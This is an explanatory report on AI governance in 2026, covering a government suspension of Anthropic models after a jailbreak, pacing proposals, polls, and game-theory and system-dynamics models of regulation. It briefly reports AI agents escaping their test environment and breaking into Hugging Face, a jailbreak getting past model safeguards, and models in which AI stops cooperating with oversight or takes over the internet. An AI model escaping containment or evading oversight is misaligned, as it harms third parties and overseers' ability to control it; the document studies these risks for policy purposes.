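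Officials seem to have learned of a jailbreak, a way of getting a model to ignore its safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes a demonstration that found only a few minor software flaws, which were already known and which other public models could find without a jailbreak. The company warned that applying the same standard across the industry would stop nearly all new releases. Anthropic had an interest in playing down the problem, but the government's letter gave no details that anyone could use to check the company's account.

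| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Fable 5 launches |
| 12 June | Order arrives; Anthropic disables both models for all customers |
| 26 June | Government lets a small group of approved organisations use Mythos 5 again |
| 30 June | Commerce Department lifts the controls |
| 1 July | Customers regain access to Fable 5 |

The order lasted 18 days, but some of its effects continued after it ended. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that Anthropic agreed in return to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for future models, and report malicious activity. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick kept the option of reimposing the controls. Anthropic also added a filter that blocks the jailbreak "in over 99% of cases", according to Poireault (2026) in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*.

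The order may also have changed the behaviour of Anthropic's main rival. In late June OpenAI released its new model, GPT-5.6, only to a small set of approved customers, at the government's request. Earlier that month Trump had signed an executive order inviting developers to show their most advanced models to the government for up to 30 days before release. OpenAI might have agreed to the request because of that executive order alone, but it had also just seen a competitor lose its best product overnight, which gave it good reason to treat the request as more than voluntary. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) called the result an "ad hoc regulatory environment".

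The order came from security officials who feared that other countries would use the models for cyberattacks or weapons, and it had little to do with public pressure. The director of the CIA compared the most advanced models to nuclear weapons. In 2025 the race with China had been the standard argument against rules for AI, but in June 2026 the same policy image supported a control because the control was aimed at foreigners. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a briefing by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, treated the order as an escalation in the use of export controls. Some European lawmakers spoke of an American "kill switch".

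The executive branch needed no outside consent to issue the order or to lift it. Anthropic asked instead for a statutory process that would let the government block unsafe models on technical grounds, a position it had taken before the order.

### From a summer incident to a September essay

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had argued in a June essay that governments were only then becoming willing to act, and he worried that their first steps were at least a year behind the technology. The Decoder, a technology news site, noted that Anthropic had until then mostly supported disclosure laws, such as California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. The company now wanted compulsory testing by outsiders for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI, and automated research that could make the other three worse.

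In the summer, OpenAI disclosed that AI agents it was testing had escaped their test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share code. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was small.

Several people in the industry discussed slowing AI development before Amodei published his best-known essay on the subject. Anthropic raised the idea in early June. In late July Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, suggested that developers might have to slow down voluntarily so that society could catch up. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, left the industry and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". More than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition asking the American government to help pace the automation of AI development.

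Four days after Coxon's announcement, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for slowing down. One was that AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. The other was the Hugging Face incident. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of agents, more capable but no better behaved, could take over the entire internet.

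The plan had three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators the kind of access an employee has, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the speed of development, with government help where the law stands in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones, as far as each side can verify what the other does.

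Under pacing, models would keep improving, but companies would take the time to make each one safe and let outsiders confirm it. Amodei thought the pause that the Future of Life Institute called for in 2023 made little sense at the time, because models were too weak to deceive anyone or carry out a cyberattack, so researchers could not have learned much from them about preventing either. Current models can do both, so researchers can learn more from studying them.

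The essay names the Hugging Face incident as a cause, which is good evidence that the incident influenced at least one chief executive but weaker evidence that it was decisive. Amodei's other reason was a trend with no single date, and Anthropic had talked of slowing down three months earlier. The essay also mentions similar but less serious incidents elsewhere in the industry, including at Anthropic. Coxon's resignation was recent news that week and may have affected the timing, though it is not part of the essay's argument.

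### Who agreed, and to what

| Person | Response in September | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | Agreed on the need to pace | Promised evaluators with similar access |
| Elon Musk, xAI | "Dario is right" | None stated at first |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | Called the direction correct | Parts of the plan need another look |
| Satya Nadella, Microsoft | Supported independent evaluators | A handful of companies must not control AI; its benefits must spread widely |

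The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown* reports that Altman and Musk replied within about a day. White's *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* adds that Hassabis and Nadella had reservations. The quick response suggests that several of these people were already near their threshold and needed only one rival to go first. Altman's remarks in July also support this reading. But they gave up nothing by agreeing publicly, and the table would look much the same if each had merely wanted to avoid seeming reckless in a week of bad news.

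The promise of outside evaluators is more informative because it exposes a company's secrets to strangers. It also fits what Amodei calls a "race to the top". *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes how Amodei asked new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice had attracted them to Anthropic. Those companies then take more interest in the practice. If this works as described, it is a reinforcing loop among firms that needs no regulator. The evidence is mostly Amodei's own recollection, although OpenAI's quick decision to match Anthropic's evaluators is a public example.

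Around the same time, however, Anthropic decided not to submit its newest model, Mythos 5.1, to Britain's AI Security Institute for testing. The evaluators a company invites in also need its permission to stay. Amodei compared them to the supervisors who work inside large banks, but bank supervisors have legal authority and a bank cannot make them leave.

### Three objections

The objection about China is the most serious, and simple arithmetic shows why. Suppose that American laboratories are L months ahead of Chinese ones, that both have been advancing at the same speed, and that the Americans slow to a fraction s of that speed. The Chinese carry on as before and draw level after t months, when

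t = L + st, which gives t = L/(1 − s).

By then the Americans have made only st months' worth of progress, so they have gained t − st months for safety work. That equals L, whatever s is. If the lead is six months, the Chinese catch up after one year if the Americans slow to half speed, and after two years if they slow to three-quarters speed. The Americans gain six months in both cases. A gentler slowdown spreads the same gain over a longer period.

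Amodei hoped for an extra year or two. If America's lead over China is shorter than that, a slowdown in America alone cannot provide that time unless the lead grows or China slows too, which is presumably why the plan combines talks with China and continued limits on exports to it. This reasoning is too pessimistic in one respect, because Chinese laboratories learn from American ones and might advance more slowly if they had less to learn. Trump put the objection more bluntly on 13 September, saying that "whoever wins AI wins".

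Other critics suspected a commercial motive. Doescher (2026), in *Why Dario Amodei needs AI regulation for Anthropic to stay on top*, argued that Anthropic needed to keep its place in what was effectively an oligopoly. AI companies had also asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption from antitrust law to coordinate a slowdown. The administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. From the other side of politics, Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the request "a ruse" and proposed a different structure for safety talks.

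The suspicion is reasonable, because an agreed speed limit tends to preserve the existing order of companies, which suits whoever is in front. DuPont had similarly mixed motives for supporting limits on CFCs. But Anthropic took on the first step alone and later delayed its own model, and neither action held back a competitor. Mixed motives are also not evidence of whether the danger is real.

David Sacks, who had been the White House's AI adviser until March and now chaired the president's council of science advisers, accepted the aim but rejected the requests that came with it. In *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, Constantin (2026) reports Sacks's argument that these companies are at the frontier, so if they think superintelligence is dangerous, they can agree not to build it. He said they do not need permission to "form a cartel" or a government approval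 process that would replace their liability for defective products. Sacks also questioned whether METR, the evaluation group that Amodei had named as an example, was independent.

Sacks had a point about the first step, which Anthropic showed required no permission. His argument is weaker on coordination. Within eight days of the essay, four consumers had sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI division under the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) describes a complaint built from the companies' public statements, including Amodei's remark that coordinating on pace would need a waiver and Altman's that OpenAI would not wait for one. The lawsuit may fail, but it shows that agreeing not to build something carries a legal risk that a company acting alone avoids.

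Liability has a limit of its own. A court can make a company pay for a hacked website, but no company could pay for the hundreds of billions of dollars of damage that Amodei had in mind, so the threat of a lawsuit loses force for the largest harms. (Europe will apply strict liability to standalone software from 9 December 2026, under a decision that predates all of these events.)

### What governments said and did that autumn

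Trump's statements are easier to follow in order.

| Date | Statement or action |
|---|---|
| 13 September | Says "We could put guardrails", but that "very negative forces" are raising fears of things that "won't happen" |
| 14 September | Calls fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax" |
| 4 October | Announces a task force, the "Super Intelligence Force", under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence |
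| Early November | Says "I don't mind guardrails", provided they do not leave the country far behind China |
| 19 November | Tells foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" need careful management, but "we oppose any form of robust regulation" |

The later entries come from reports by the Associated Press, the Washington Examiner, Reuters and Bloomberg. Trump's position changed mostly in emphasis between September and November, though a task force was also created. He had mentioned guardrails on 13 September, the day before the "hoax" remark, and he still opposed strong regulation in late November. His administration's strictest act, the June order, came before these statements.

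Hallas (2026, *What you need to know about the AI guardrails debate*) wrote in mid-September that Trump's dismissals were putting him at odds with industry leaders and Congress. Two days later, Sacks suggested that Coxon's resignation had been "orchestrated" (Hallas, 2026, *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*). The earlier calls from Anthropic and Altman count against the idea that the resignation alone, staged or not, set off the debate.

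The exchange in mid-September has most of the parts of an attention loop. The essay made news, reporters asked Trump about it at his golf course in Ireland, and his answer made more news. Sacks and the Chinese foreign ministry then responded, and editorials followed, such as the Washington Free Beacon's *Hey Dario* (2026), which said Amodei might be the most annoying chief executive in the country. Nobody has established the remaining link, that the coverage raised public concern. To show that, a pollster would have to have asked the same question just before and just after that week.

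China's tone changed in a similar way to Trump's. On 14 September a foreign ministry spokesman accused American companies of "fearmongering", and China had no plans to slow down. Yet at about the same time Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, was warning that AI could threaten the Communist Party. Later in September the White House announced a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. In November an essay in *Qiushi*, the party's theoretical journal, warned that advanced models already showed signs of escaping human constraints. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called it the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. The alarm already existed within the Chinese state in September and became more prominent over the autumn. China's economic planners also promised faster legislation on AI, but so far it is only a promise.

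On 16 October Politico published a draft AI safety bill that Anthropic had been circulating but had not meant to make public. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that under the draft, evaluators would need no licence, and the government could block a model only by convincing a court that a catastrophe was imminent. The bill would also override some state laws, though Anthropic conceded that this wording was "not precise enough". Safety advocates thought the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress.

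Six weeks later, Amodei's second essay proposed a stricter system in which government agencies, or outside organisations they license, would test the most advanced models. The government could block a model's release or its use inside the company through a defined administrative process. Criticism of the draft probably contributed to this, given the timing and how closely the changes match the complaints. It is a small example of outsiders changing a company's position by making its private position public, much as *Boston Phoenix* readers learned of Harvard's laboratory in 1976.

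The question of state laws remains the likeliest obstacle, as it was for the American privacy bills.

### Polls, money and data centres

Americans told pollsters they were worried about AI, but the questions measured different things. In the October poll reported in AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), 64 per cent said AI was developing too fast, including majorities of both parties, and 8 per cent said too slowly. In a September Quinnipiac poll, 73 per cent were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Our World in Data compared five surveys and found more negative than positive views of AI in every one.

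The 73 per cent includes everyone who was "somewhat" concerned, which could include people who rarely think about the subject. Someone can also think AI is moving too fast because of jobs, children's homework or fake videos, and never think of extinction. Respondents did not rank AI against the cost of living in either question, so the results cannot show how many votes it influenced.

Two political networks tried to make AI an election issue. Leading the Future, an industry-backed fund launched in 2025, favours light regulation. Public First Action, which received $20 million from Anthropic in February 2026, supports candidates who want stronger rules.

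Estimates of the two sides' spending differ because people count different things. Leading the Future's original promise, for example, was about twice what it raised in 2025. Each network also has several legally separate groups, so money that moves between them can be counted twice. If a parent fund raises $10 million and passes it to a sister fund that spends $8 million on advertisements, the total is $10 million counting new donations, $20 million counting both funds' receipts, and $8 million counting advertisements. Non-profit groups can keep their donors' names private, which makes double counting harder to spot.

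In the midterm elections of November 2026, voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local measures on the subject. These measures were about a narrower question than the races for Congress, which are a poor guide to opinion on AI because people also vote on prices, immigration and the president.

A result that lopsided is very unlikely to be due to chance, but selection may explain part of it. Measures usually reach the ballot where opponents are already organised, so the 41 places are not a representative sample of the country. Even so, opponents of other projects often get a measure on the ballot and lose, as opponents of nuclear power did in California and six other states in 1976.

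Electricity bills and the local effects of construction are the simplest explanation for votes against data centres. A data centre uses a great deal of power, takes up land and may need new transmission lines, and nearby residents can stop the building by voting. Fear of losing jobs to AI explains the votes less well, because rejecting a data centre gives up construction work and does not stop local employers from using AI. Fear of catastrophe is the weakest explanation as a direct motive, because the company can train the same model in another county.

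Still, a voter who distrusts AI for any of these reasons has few other chances to vote on it. A vote on a data centre may therefore reflect several worries, just as opposition to reactors drew people who feared radiation, disliked utilities or wanted to keep their view. Researchers could try to separate the motives by comparing these votes with votes on warehouses or factories of similar size. If data centres did much worse, dislike of AI itself would be the likely reason. They could also check whether opposition was strongest where electricity prices had risen most.

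Whatever the motive, the measures gave opponents a new venue. Federal officials and AI companies have argued mostly about models, but county voters can affect the buildings and power supply that models need. Higher utility bills could set off the incident-response loop here without any accident. The effect on AI development may be small for now, since there are many counties and developers need only some of them.

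### A six-week delay

Amodei announced on 30 November, in the essay that set out principles for a law, that Anthropic had delayed the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to work on security and alignment (making a model's aims match what its developers intend). No incident had prompted the delay, and smaller-scale research would continue. As an experiment, the company would also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve later ones.

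The essay still rejected a pause. Its proposed law would include a longer waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days, to keep AI systems from building their own successors without human involvement.

The day after, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) presented estimates from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that wants a pause. In the group's model, the six-week training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, and the waiting periods postpone them by more.

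| Wait before each new model helps with AI research | Delay until AI fully automates AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
| 60–90 days | about 2 months | about 3.5–5 months |

The 42-day delay therefore shrinks to 2 or 3 days, about 6 per cent of its original length. This is probably because the researchers keep improving their methods with the models they already have, so the run that begins in January has a better design than it would have had in November. A waiting period repeats with every new model, so its effects accumulate. Three models in a row would add three full waits if nobody could work without the newest model, but people continue working with older ones, so the total delay is smaller.

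These are medians from wide ranges. The figures for the longer wait assume that it starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement, an assumption Lifland calls generous. The model probably understates the effect of the training delay slightly, but even if the true effect were several times larger, it would be only a couple of weeks.

Lifland welcomed the waiting periods partly as practice. He and Amodei disagree more deeply about how much time safety research needs. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks very small. Lifland expects the research to take many years, far longer than the American lead over China, so he wants the United States to pause as soon as possible and negotiate an international slowdown.

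The delay could still matter politically. It could make it easier for a rival to take the next step, or it could calm people. Experiments by Malhotra and colleagues suggest that the delay would calm people less than a similar step by the whole industry, because voluntary programmes reduced demand for regulation most when every company took part.

### Talk, conduct and law

| | Changed in 2026 | Position in early December |
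|---|---|---|
| Talk | Heads of leading laboratories call for pacing; Trump accepts some guardrails; a party journal in China warns of loss of control | Trump still opposes "robust regulation" |
| Company conduct | Outside evaluators, delayed training, a 14-day wait | Evaluators at work at Anthropic; all of it voluntary |
| Binding law | Export controls on two models | Lifted after 18 days, with power to reimpose them |

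What people said about AI changed more than anything else. In 2023 the heads of the same companies signed a one-sentence statement about the risk of extinction from AI, but kept building it as fast as they could. In 2026 they said development should slow down.

There is a fair case that this is a systemic shift, partly because the responses were of a new kind. The government removed a commercial model from the market, apparently for the first time, and outsiders began working inside a laboratory with roughly the same access as its staff. The White House's Accord on Super Intelligence recommends similar steps for the whole industry. The responses also seem large relative to the incidents that prompted them. The Hugging Face incident injured nobody, and the jailbreak behind the June order was minor if Anthropic described it correctly, but both had consequences that earlier incidents did not.

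The first argument against a systemic shift concerns who makes the decisions. Anthropic decided how much access its evaluators would get and how long its delay would last, and it can change either. The June order moved a decision from a company to the government, but for less than three weeks and under powers the government already had. The August review process for new models is voluntary, and its terms were still unclear in September. The laws that bind AI developers most firmly, such as SB 53, date from 2025 or earlier.

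Persistence cannot yet be tested, because public concern has not faded. The same was true at the end of 2025, though there are now more promises to monitor and hardly any more laws.

The case against a systemic shift is stronger for now. A change in who makes the rules requires someone other than the companies to have the power to stop them, and the only such power used in 2026 was an export control designed for another purpose. A federal law that made evaluators compulsory and let an agency block a model would immediately qualify as a change in kind. Without such a law, the clearest evidence will come from what companies do when waiting becomes expensive, beginning with whether Anthropic starts its postponed run in January or delays it again.

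## Attempts to model and predict shifts in AI governance

Whether the promises of 2026 become law depends on how companies, officials and the public react to one another. Several research groups have modeled these reactions with equations. Their models are good for identifying what a safe outcome requires, but poor for predicting whether or when the rules will change.

### A game of users, developers and regulators

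*Trust AI Regulation?* (Alalawi, Bova and colleagues, 2024) models three groups with two choices each. Users either adopt an AI system or don't. Developers build it safely, which costs extra, or unsafely. Regulators enforce the rules, which also costs money, or are lax.

In one example, a user gains 4 from a safe system and only a fraction of that from an unsafe one, with the fraction negative if the system does more harm than good. A developer earns 4 when a user adopts its system, pays 0.5 for safety and loses 1.5 if a regulator punishes it. A regulator receives 4 when a user adopts AI, for instance from taxes on sales. It pays 0.5 to enforce the rules and another 0.5 to punish an offender. The table shows each side's net payoff when users adopt.

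| Developer | Regulator | Developer's payoff | Regulator's payoff | Regulator's payoff with a reward of 2 per offender caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Enforces | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Safe | Lax | 3.5 | 4 | 4 |
| Unsafe | Enforces | 2.5 | 3 | 5 |
| Unsafe | Lax | 4 | 4 | 4 |

A developer facing a regulator that enforces the rules does better by being safe. But without the reward, a regulator does better by being lax whatever the developer does, so enforcement dies out and developers stop being safe. Users then keep using unsafe AI if it still benefits them, and otherwise stop using it. A bigger fine would not help, because no regulator would impose it.

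The players do not work any of this out in advance. They copy others in their own group who seem to be doing well. A player with average payoff f_A who looks at another with payoff f_B switches to the other's strategy with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−β(f_B − f_A))),

where β measures how strongly people respond to success. At the paper's value of 0.1, players copy someone who earns 1 more than they do 52.5 per cent of the time, instead of 50. Good strategies therefore spread slowly, and a bad one can win for a while by luck. Players also try a strategy at random now and then.

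A government could reward regulators for each offender they catch. With a reward of 2, enforcing yields 1 more than being lax when the developer is unsafe and 0.5 less when the developer is safe, so regulators gain from enforcing only while more than a third of developers are unsafe. If users keep adopting, the result is a version of the incident-response loop in which regulators enforce, developers become safe, regulators become lax because they find no offenders, and developers become unsafe again.

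The cycle stops if users know which regulators are lax and refuse to adopt AI that those regulators oversee. A lax regulator then receives nothing, while one that enforces the rules on safe developers still gets 3.5. Safe development can survive only if the fine exceeds the extra cost of safety and the regulator's income from adoption exceeds the cost of enforcement. If enforcement costs 5 instead of 0.5, a regulator loses money even when every user adopts AI and every developer is safe.

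This remedy relies heavily on the assumption that a regulator's income depends on what users choose, but most agencies get their budgets from legislators. The Atomic Energy Commission did have a stake in the growth of its industry, but it responded by promoting reactors, because the public could not see how lax it was. Alalawi and colleagues acknowledge that the model also leaves out competition between companies and the possibility that companies will move abroad. Its numbers are illustrative and do not measure how close any real country is to a threshold.

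### Journalists, repeat customers and chatbots as players

Users have to learn from someone which regulators or developers to avoid. Balabanova, Bashir and colleagues (2025), in *Media and responsible AI governance*, added journalists and other commentators as a fourth group. A commentator can pay to investigate or simply guess. Investigating is worthwhile if

y × p × (b + c) > cost of investigating,

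where y is the share of users who follow the commentators' advice, p is the chance that a guess is wrong, b is the gain in reputation from being right, and c is the loss from being wrong. Suppose that everyone follows the advice, half of all guesses are wrong, and a mistake costs 1. If an investigation costs 0.5, any gain from being right is enough. If it costs 5, the gain must exceed 9. When it falls short, factual reporting collapses and unsafe development increases.

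The outcome also depends on whom the commentators investigate. If they expose unsafe developers, safe development can survive without enforcement, because users avoid the products that commentators warn about. Regulators then stop enforcing. If commentators expose lax regulators instead, enforcement is still necessary, and the outcome resembles that of the earlier game with well-informed users.

Commentators in this model compete only on accuracy, and the model has no attention loop in which one story makes another more likely. Yet the leaked chromosome study at Love Canal and Arpad Pusztai's potato experiment helped push governments and supermarkets to act, even though other scientists rejected or disputed them. The model is therefore more useful for understanding the value of good reporting than for understanding sudden change.

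*Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026) has users deal with the same developer ten times and defines trust as checking less often. Users who check will drop an unsafe product after one use. In the paper's example, a developer facing such users earns an average of 3.5 a round with a safe product and 0.39 with an unsafe one. If users never check, it can earn 3.9 a round with an unsafe product.

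In the simulations, the outcome depended on the cost to users of checking a developer, relative to the benefit of 4 they got from safe AI. When the cost was low, developers became safe. At a cost of 0.5, the market cycled, as users stopped checking developers who had behaved well and those developers then took advantage. At a cost of 1, users gave up checking, developers became unsafe, and users abandoned AI.

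The paper's stability conditions also imply hysteresis. If unsafe AI is harmful and the fine exceeds the cost of safety, a market in which everyone uses safe AI is stable, but so is one in which nobody uses AI and developers neglect safety. A developer without customers gains nothing by paying for safety, so raising the fine after users have left would not bring them back.

Bashir and colleagues also ran the game with players who learned by trial and error instead of copying others. When these players chose at random a tenth of the time, 56 per cent of developers stayed safe even at a cost of 2 per check. The random choices kept a few checkers in the market, which was enough to make cheating risky.

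*Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* (Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues, 2025) gave two language models, GPT-4o and Mistral Large, the payoffs of the three-group game and had them play users, developers and regulators. In single rounds, making users' trust depend on the regulator's reputation made the GPT-4o players more trusting and more compliant. With Mistral, the same change led users to refuse AI, developers to cut corners and regulators to enforce nothing. Over ten rounds, GPT-4o's developers and regulators began cooperatively but became less cooperative, while Mistral's became less cooperative at first and then recovered.

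The choice of language model mattered at least as much as the policy being tested. Buscemi and colleagues suspect that opinions about real regulators in the training data affected the players' choices. Experiments like these provide some evidence about the language models, but only weak evidence about how people would behave.

### Capability and the limits on it

The games describe where a system ends up, but developers and governments also care about how fast it gets there. *Systems Dynamics Model for Pausing AI*, posted by WillPetillo, lwen2027 and colleagues on the forum LessWrong in June 2026, presents a simulation that is mainly about speed. System dynamics tracks quantities that build up, such as the water in a bath, and the flows that fill or drain them. In this model, AI capability makes further capability easier to develop. It also causes harm, which leads to public grievance and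 then to regulation that slows development. Activists speed up the process that turns harm into regulation, and industry slows it down.

The post includes a miniature version, which it describes in words. Two equations reproduce the behaviour it describes. If C is capability and L is the strength of the limits on it, in the same units, then both grow in proportion to the gap between them:

dC/dt = a(C − L)

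dL/dt = k(C − L)

Subtracting the second line from the first shows how the gap changes:

d(C − L)/dt = (a − k)(C − L)

If a is larger than k, the gap and capability both grow exponentially. If they are equal, the gap stays the same and capability rises in a straight line. Capability levels off only if k exceeds a, meaning that limits respond to the gap faster than capability does. Its final height is then the starting capability plus the starting gap divided by (k/a − 1). These results agree with the post, which reports the same three outcomes and states that everything except the ratio of the two rates affects only the timing and the height.

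The table starts with a capability of 10 and no limits, and sets a at 0.2 a year.

| k | Capability after 10 years | After 20 years | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 44 | 138 | Grows exponentially |
| 0.2 | 30 | 50 | Rises by 2 a year |
| 0.4 | 18.6 | 19.8 | Levels off at 20 |

Laws take time to pass, so limits may respond to the gap as it was some years earlier. With k at 0.4 and a delay of two years, capability climbs to about 23 before settling back to 20. With a delay of four years, it first reaches about 41, and each later swing is bigger than the last. If the delay is longer than about three years, having k larger than a is no longer enough to make capability settle.

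The equations allow capability to fall after it overshoots, but in practice researchers do not forget a method, and nobody can take back model weights once a company has published them. If capability cannot fall, it stays at 23 or 41, and the delay does permanent damage.

The value of k depends on every step of the incident-response loop. If each of five steps passes on 80 per cent of the pressure, about 33 per cent remains after the fifth. WillPetillo and colleagues therefore think that seemingly mild transparency laws may matter a great deal if they let governments respond sooner to the next incident. They also suggest that a public overreaction could make up for losses at other steps in the loop.

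The miniature model's least realistic assumption is that k is constant. The industry-growth loop lowers k as capability rises, because richer companies can lobby harder. Oversight may also become more difficult for technical reasons. EleutherAI's *dynamical models of ai governability* presents a model of an "oversight race" in which growing complexity makes AI systems harder to measure, and the systems eventually stop cooperating with oversight.

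WillPetillo and colleagues acknowledge the full model's weaknesses. It combines many uncertain and controversial assumptions. It scores capability from 0 to 1, where 1 means AI that matches humans in general capability, and many of its assumptions break down at that point. It treats incidents as a steady average rate, which leaves out focusing events, one of the main sources of sudden change. The team took implausible simulation results as a sign that the model's logic was wrong. This is a sensible way to build a model, but it means that plausible results are not evidence that the model is right.

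The team also lacked the time and suitable tools for a sensitivity analysis, which varies each input over a reasonable range to see whether the conclusions hold. This omission is serious because doubling k from 0.2 to 0.4 in the table turns endless growth into a plateau, and nobody has measured either rate nearly that precisely. The team regards the diagram of causes as its main product and the simulation as a check on consistency. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* likewise presents simulation as a way to reveal unintended consequences rather than to make predictions.

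### Governing what nobody can predict

If shifts in AI governance are hard to predict, governments can try to choose rules that don't depend on prediction. Kolt and colleagues derive three principles from the study of complex systems, in which many parts interact and small faults can spread widely.

1. Regulators should be able to act early and on a large scale. A flaw in a popular automated trading tool, for example, could affect thousands of firms at once. Human reviewers could not check them all, so automated oversight may be necessary despite its own risks.
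2. Rules should change as information arrives. Open-ended standards cope better with surprises than detailed rules that try to anticipate every case.
3. Regulators should accept weaker evidence when a harm could spread quickly. They might tighten a safety standard after worrying interim test results, for instance, without waiting for the final ones.

The third principle depends on how the harm grows. Suppose a possible fault would cause damage of 1 now, doubling every month, and a safeguard costs 2 a month. After six months, the damage would be 64 and the safeguard would have cost 12. Installing the safeguard now is worthwhile if the chance that the fault is real exceeds 12/64, or about 19 per cent. If the damage instead grew by 1 a month, it would reach only 7, which is less than the cost of the safeguard.

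Regulators may not know early on which kind of growth they face, which is a version of Collingridge's dilemma. Kolt and colleagues suggest looking at how closely an AI system is connected to other systems, such as power grids or financial markets. Regulators can at least observe these connections before anything goes wrong.

A drawback of the second principle is that rules that are easy to improve are usually also easy to remove. Kolt and colleagues list President Biden's executive order among the frameworks that could adapt, since a president can modify such an order at any time. For the same reason, President Trump was able to revoke it on his first day back in office.

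### Early-warning signals

Ecologists and climate scientists have looked for signs that a system is about to change abruptly. *Early-warning signals for critical transitions* (Marten Scheffer and colleagues, 2009) reviews the idea. A system near a tipping point often recovers more slowly from small disturbances, so its fluctuations become larger and last longer.

If each round of attention in the attention loop is g times the previous one, plus some attention from random new stories, both effects follow from g.

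| g | Rounds until attention falls by half | Size of fluctuations (variance), compared with g = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1.0 | 1.3 times |
| 0.80 | 3.1 | 2.8 times |
| 0.90 | 6.6 | 5.3 times |
| 0.95 | 13.5 | 10.3 times |

A researcher could track whether minor stories about a technology take longer to fade than they used to. If they do, the next major shock may have unusually large effects.

Watching for warning signals has worked in at least one controlled test. In 2011, Stephen Carpenter and colleagues reported slowly adding predatory fish to a lake until its food web changed. By comparing the lake with a neighbouring one they left alone, they detected warning signals more than a year before the change was complete.

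Political data are much worse. The lake researchers could take frequent readings, whereas Pew asks Americans about their concern over AI once a year. Researchers also have no neighbouring country without AI to use as a comparison. Concern has stayed high since 2023, which might be the slow recovery that the theory describes, but might equally be a normal response to the steady release of new and more capable AI systems.

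Some shifts give no such warning even in theory. Slow recovery is a sign that a system is losing stability, but a large enough shock can shift even a stable system. Fluctuations in American opinion about AI would not have revealed that an election fought mostly over other issues would lead to the repeal of Biden's order.

### Tipping points in society

Other researchers have tried to measure how many people it takes to change everyone else's behaviour. In an experiment by Damon Centola and colleagues (2018), online groups first agreed on a name for a face in a photograph. The researchers then added people who insisted on a different name. The rest of the group usually switched if these people made up about a quarter or more of it, but kept the old name if they made up less.

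The result is good evidence that tipping points exist, but it is a poor guide to when laws will change. The participants were choosing an arbitrary name and benefited from agreeing with one another. None of them had a financial stake in the old name or the power to veto the new one. Half of American adults have been more concerned than excited about AI since 2023, twice the share that tipped these groups, yet Congress has still not passed a law on the most advanced models. Legislation may depend mainly on the thresholds of a few committee chairs and party leaders, and Granovetter's model of crowds shows how much small differences between such people's thresholds can matter.

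Climate researchers have looked for tipping points that governments could trigger on purpose. Ilona Otto and colleagues (2020) used experts' judgements to identify candidates such as ending fossil fuel subsidies and getting investors to sell their shares in fossil fuel companies. Manjana Milkoreit objected in *Social tipping points everywhere?* (2023) that scholars were applying the term too freely. A rapid change that people welcome can look like a tipping point even if nobody has shown that it had a threshold or sustained itself. The objection is sound, and few shifts in regulation have evidence comparable to that for solar power, which probably qualifies as a tipping point because researchers have measured both how rising sales lower its price and how lower prices raise its sales.

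### Forecasts of a warning incident

People worried about AI have argued for years over whether a frightening but limited accident, which they call a warning shot, would bring regulation. In 2020 the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo asked online for plausible examples, and defined a warning shot as an event that makes many governments and researchers much more worried. This definition is circular because it counts only the incidents that people respond to. Birkland avoided this problem by speaking of "potential" focusing events.

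Nate Soares, who led the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in 2022 that such incidents probably would not change much. He pointed out that even the Covid-19 pandemic had not led governments to ban experiments that make viruses more dangerous. By contrast, in *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and others published in 2025, a leaked memo about a misbehaving AI system causes public outrage and leads the government to take a direct role in overseeing the company.

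After AI agents broke into Hugging Face in the summer of 2026, company heads called for slower development and promised to admit outside evaluators, but Congress had passed no law by early December. On legislation, events so far fit Soares's view better than the view that a warning would matter. The people who expected a warning to matter were right about the companies' statements, although industry leaders were discussing a slowdown before the incident could have had its full effect. The strongest government action of the year, the June export order, followed a jailbreak that caused no known harm and that few people would have expected to serve as the warning shot.

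It is too early to say that the incident failed to produce a law. Congress took about 17 months to pass the Oil Pollution Act after the *Exxon Valdez* ran aground, and that was an unusually clear case of a focusing event leading to legislation.

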